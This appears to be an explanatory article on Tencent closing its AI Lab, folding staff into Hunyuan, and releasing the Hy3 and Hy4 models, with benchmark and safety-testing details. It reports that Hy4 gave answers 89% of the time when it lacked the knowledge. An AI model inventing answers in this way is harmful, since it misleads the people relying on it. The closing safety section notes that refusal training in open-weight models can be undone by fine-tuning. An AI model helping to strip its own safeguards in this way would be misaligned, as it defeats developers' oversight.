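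"Some personnel" and "core" staff could refer to the same people, if Tencent took the researchers it most wanted for language models and left out the others. None of these accounts gives a number. The lab had more than 250 scientists and engineers in 2017, but its size when it closed is unknown. It is also unknown what happened to anyone who joined neither Hunyuan nor the university centre.

If the report about the speech team is right, those researchers did not come under Yao in March. The head of the Multimodal Model Department now reported to TEG's president, Shan Lu, so Hunyuan's text and multimodal work stayed separate for another four months.

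Jie Jiang, the only senior manager known to have held posts in both organisations, stopped being the lab's director, but accounts differ on what else Jiang lost. The Heart of Machines reported that Jiang's other management duties did not change, in which case Jiang would have kept the two data departments whose heads had reportedly answered to Jiang since December. Caixin, in its headline on the day of the notice, called Jiang the head of large models and reported that Jiang's work had passed to Yao.

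### The lab's other research

Little is known about what became of the lab's work on games, medicine and protein structure. The Heart of Machines did not report who would continue any of it. Another team can take over a finished product more easily than a research programme, so Miying, the lab's medical imaging system, may have had better prospects than the protein work, though this is a guess.

Hunyuan has since done some scientific work of its own. When it released Hy4, its latest large model, in November, it also published two small specialised models that Hy4 had helped to develop using Hyra 2.0, Tencent's software for automated research. One, HyCell, produces compact descriptions of single cells. According to Tencent's results, reported by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *腾讯Hy4开眼了！* (2026), HyCell matched the overall performance of Stack, the leading model of its kind, on seven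 collections of cell data outside its training data, with about a fourteenth of Stack's parameters. The other, HyPDE, predicts how physical systems such as fluids change over time. It made smaller errors than its strongest rival on nine of thirteen datasets when predicting one step ahead, and on eight for the longest predictions.

There is no sign that either model grew out of AI Lab's research. Hunyuan's work on games does not obviously continue Juewu either, because Juewu played games, whereas Tencent trained Hy4 with its games division to help people write them.

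### The case for closing a laboratory

On 19 March, the day before the notice, Yao reportedly said the aim was to remove barriers between departments. That aim addresses the complaint that Tencent had scattered its expertise, though a company can connect departments without closing one.

覃 quotes an unnamed person in the AI industry who argues that research is still valuable, but that the model is now the product and improves through researchers' judgement and quick trial and error. In this person's view, research and engineering therefore have to work together, as they do at OpenAI, with no handover between them. 覃 adds that younger companies such as Anthropic organised themselves around a model from the start, while Google, Alibaba and Tencent had to regroup people who already worked in separate laboratories.

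Alibaba did this about three years before Tencent. Its research institute, DAMO Academy, had worked on machine intelligence, quantum computing and satellite communications, among other fields. According to one of 覃's sources, its successive leaders disagreed about whether it should do basic or applied research. Two Alibaba teams were building competing large models until about 2022, when one lost and its staff joined the other. The combined team became the core of Qwen, Alibaba's model family. In 2023 Alibaba moved the academy's language and vision researchers to a laboratory in its cloud business. It never formally closed the academy, but few scientists remain there.

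The comparison with Alibaba gives the argument some support, since Qwen became one of the leading Chinese model families. But it also suggests that one reorganisation may not be enough. Alibaba separated its consumer assistant from the model team at the end of 2024, then brought models, cloud services and consumer products back together in March 2026. Qwen's technical leader, Junyang Lin, left the same month.

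The obvious objection to the closure is that it leaves exploratory research without a department. Hunyuan has released a major model roughly every two months since February, counting previews, and a department on that schedule has little reason to keep people on protein structure for five years. Google recently disbanded the team behind AlphaFold, its protein-structure program, and moved many of the researchers to its Gemini models. Some core members left the company. 覃 counters that Google still does science, but increasingly with tools built on Gemini. HyCell and HyPDE follow the same pattern at Tencent. They show that a model team can produce useful scientific tools, but producing them is not quite the same as keeping specialists who choose their own problems.

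The objection may apply to language models too. 虎嗅网's *Hy4，很好，很腾讯* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, argued that Hunyuan had become an integrator of other companies' ideas. Hy4's preview version used DeepSeek's attention design, which saves computation on long inputs by relating each token to only part of the earlier text, and DeepSeek's method for predicting several tokens at once. A caching technique that speeds up this kind of attention came from Zhipu, another Chinese developer. Hunyuan acknowledged both companies' influence. The commentary warned that Tencent would struggle if DeepSeek stopped publishing its designs, and that the Hunyuan team was too busy absorbing them to invent its own.

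A research laboratory might produce such inventions, but the known contributions to Hunyuan's earlier designs came from the people building the models. Keeping AI Lab therefore probably would not have made Hy4 more original. Cheng also reported that a research group inside the language department might turn to world models, which suggests that Yao wanted to keep some long-term research, though only in fields close to Hunyuan's own.

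### One department for all models

Tencent announced on 23 July that it was merging the language and multimodal departments, both less than fifteen months old, into a Foundation Model Department under Yao. The merger put Yao in charge of images, video, speech and 3D as well as text. Tencent said it wanted to make development more efficient and to find out how intelligent a model that handles every kind of input can become.

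The technical case for the merger is fairly good. A multimodal researcher told 36Kr that models could already recognise the content of text, images and video with more than 85% accuracy, and that the hard part was reasoning about what it meant, which also depends on the language model. The merger also had a commercial motive. A Yuanbao product manager said that people would pay for help with documents, presentations and research reports, but not for image recognition, which so many services offered free.

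The leadership of multimodal work changed almost completely during the year. In January, a National Business Daily headline reported that Tianyu Pang, a young scientist, was about to join the multimodal team. Yonglong Tian, who had worked with Yao at OpenAI, arrived in early July to develop models that connect images and language. Wu and Li reported that Zhong Zhao, who led work on algorithms for generating images and video from text, left the company around the same time.

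Han Hu, who had led research on multimodal understanding, then resigned. Hu had already moved to the language department, reporting to Yao, before news of the resignation came out. 36Kr identified Tian as Hu's successor. In August a source close to Tencent told Wu and Li that the role of Liefeng Bo, the former head of the Multimodal Model Department, would probably change, and that Tian might become the real head of multimodal work. In September, TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026) relayed a Chinese report that Tian now had the post. Bo's current role is unclear.

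On the language side, Yao hired several people from Seed, ByteDance's model group, to work on infrastructure and post-training. None of the people named in these reports is known to have come from AI Lab. The reported senior appointments all went to people from outside, though the lab's former staff may well be doing important work in the new department.

### Money and computing power

Tencent planned to double the 18 billion yuan it had spent on new AI products, and it raised its capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 to nearly three times that of a year earlier. It had been spending less than Alibaba, with capital spending of 79.2 billion yuan in 2025 against Alibaba's 126 billion in the financial year to March 2026, though neither figure is for AI alone.

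There is better evidence that Hunyuan was short of chips. A Hunyuan researcher told 36Kr that Yao had repeatedly pressed Tencent's executives for more computing power. In August Dowson Tong, the executive in charge of Yuanbao, publicly conceded that a serious shortage had slowed both training and products, according to 爱范儿's *实测混元Hy4 Preview* (2026). The shortage had worsened for a while after Hy3's release in July, because demand for the model strained Tencent's capacity to run it.

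### From HY 2.0 to Hy4

HY 2.0, Hunyuan's flagship before the closure, had 406 billion parameters. Hy3, released in preview in April and in full on 6 July, was smaller, with 295 billion parameters, of which 21 billion are active for each token. Tencent nevertheless claimed that it matched flagship models two to five times its size. A week after release, total use of Hy3 was more than 68 times that of the previous generation. This figure measures popularity rather than capability, and Tencent had built the model into many of its own products.

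Hy4 is much larger, with 770 billion parameters, 49 billion of them active, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). Tencent released a preview in August and the full model on 4 November. Hy4 can take in about a million tokens and is the first Hy flagship that can interpret images and video and operate a computer through its screen.

*腾讯混元Hy4去同福客栈打工，干得怎么样？*, a column by 数智奔流 (2026), has the most useful outside results. The table shows them alongside Tencent's own test on financial work. Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

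| Test | Run by | Hy4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (general ability) | Artificial Analysis, an independent tester | 35 | 46 |
| 579 real financial tasks, graded blind | Tencent, with 213 financial professionals | 3.04 | 2.68 |

The two results conflict, probably because Tencent had trained Hy4 on tens of thousands of financial tasks. The professionals did not know which model had produced which answer, so their result is some evidence of quality, but only for this kind of work. Hy4 also scored 31% on FrontierCode 2.0, a demanding programming test, the best result for a Chinese model. It cost about $0.78 per task to run in Artificial Analysis's tests, roughly a tenth as much as Grok 4.7, which had the same index score.

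Hy4's main weakness was reliability. Artificial Analysis found that when the model did not know the answer to a factual question, it gave one anyway 89% of the time. Tencent reported that in its internal tests the share of answers containing false statements had fallen from 12.95% in the preview to 7.2%. Both findings can be true, because Tencent tested work in which the model could search for information, whereas Artificial Analysis tested what it did when it lacked the knowledge.

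There is less outside evidence on long tasks. A user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face reported that the preview solved 15 of 77 tasks on Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of extended work on a computer. According to 虎嗅网's commentary, the preview had improved most in using tools and in engineering, and much less in mathematics and pure reasoning. Tencent said in November that Hy4 was still far behind the best closed models, particularly on the company's own hardest tests in mathematics and long software projects.

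These scores compare Hy4 with its rivals in November and do not measure Hunyuan's progress since HY 2.0. The models clearly improved, but it is unclear how much closing AI Lab contributed, because Tencent changed nearly everything else in the same months.

The closure's effect on Tencent's models is hard to isolate. Tencent had rebuilt its training infrastructure in February, before it dissolved the lab, and the preview of Hy3 came out about a month after the notice. Researchers who moved in late March could have helped with the last stages of Hy3's training, but hardly with its design or most of its pre-training. They could have contributed a good deal to Hy4, but that model also had more than twice as many parameters and an architecture borrowed largely from DeepSeek, and new colleagues from ByteDance and OpenAI worked on it.

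The Chinese outlet LatePost reported that a faulty batch of data harmed Hy3's performance in late May, and that Yao warned the team that anyone who let it happen again would have to leave. The models had also begun to speed up their own development. Tencent said that the Hy4 preview had found bottlenecks in the system that ran it and raised the system's throughput by 31.8%. The full Hy4 later sped up the training of smaller models with the same design by 20.1%.

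Isolating the effect of the closure would require comparing Hunyuan with a version that had the same chips, data and recruits but in which AI Lab stayed separate. The closest thing to evidence is that Hunyuan struggled before the closure, but it also had less computing power then.

On 21 November, in Tencent's first public question-and-answer session about Hunyuan, Yao's team said the next model would be considerably larger again. The team also promised small models for cheap or local use.

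### Safety work after the closure

Tencent put more emphasis on safety with Hy4 than its earlier Hunyuan releases had suggested. According to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026), the company filtered out training material on developing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing. It kept only "defensive" content, including how to repair software flaws and how to write proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that a flaw is real. The distinction between defensive and offensive content is thin, because proof-of-concept code can need little further work to become an attack.

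Tencent's internal experts examined records of the model at work to assess biological risks. They found that Hy4 was strong in basic biology but much weaker at turning it into an experiment someone could carry out, and they saw no sign that it made biological or chemical harm significantly easier. Tencent's security specialists found no increased risk that the model would help people break into software. Tencent published the model's weights on 20 November with a system card, a document that sets out the safety tests, their results and the known risks, as 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026) reported.

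Tencent's announcements do not name the team that does Hunyuan's safety testing or alignment research, so it is unknown whether anyone from AI Lab took up this work.

All the testers described in the announcements worked for Tencent. Outside checks matter more for Hy4 than for a closed model, because its licence allows anyone to modify it and Tencent also published the base model, which lacks the later training that shapes Hy4's behaviour. When anyone can modify a model, leaving attack techniques out of its training data is a sounder precaution than teaching it to refuse, because other developers can often undo that teaching with a little fine-tuning. But someone with the right data and enough computing power could still teach Hy4 much of what Tencent left out.
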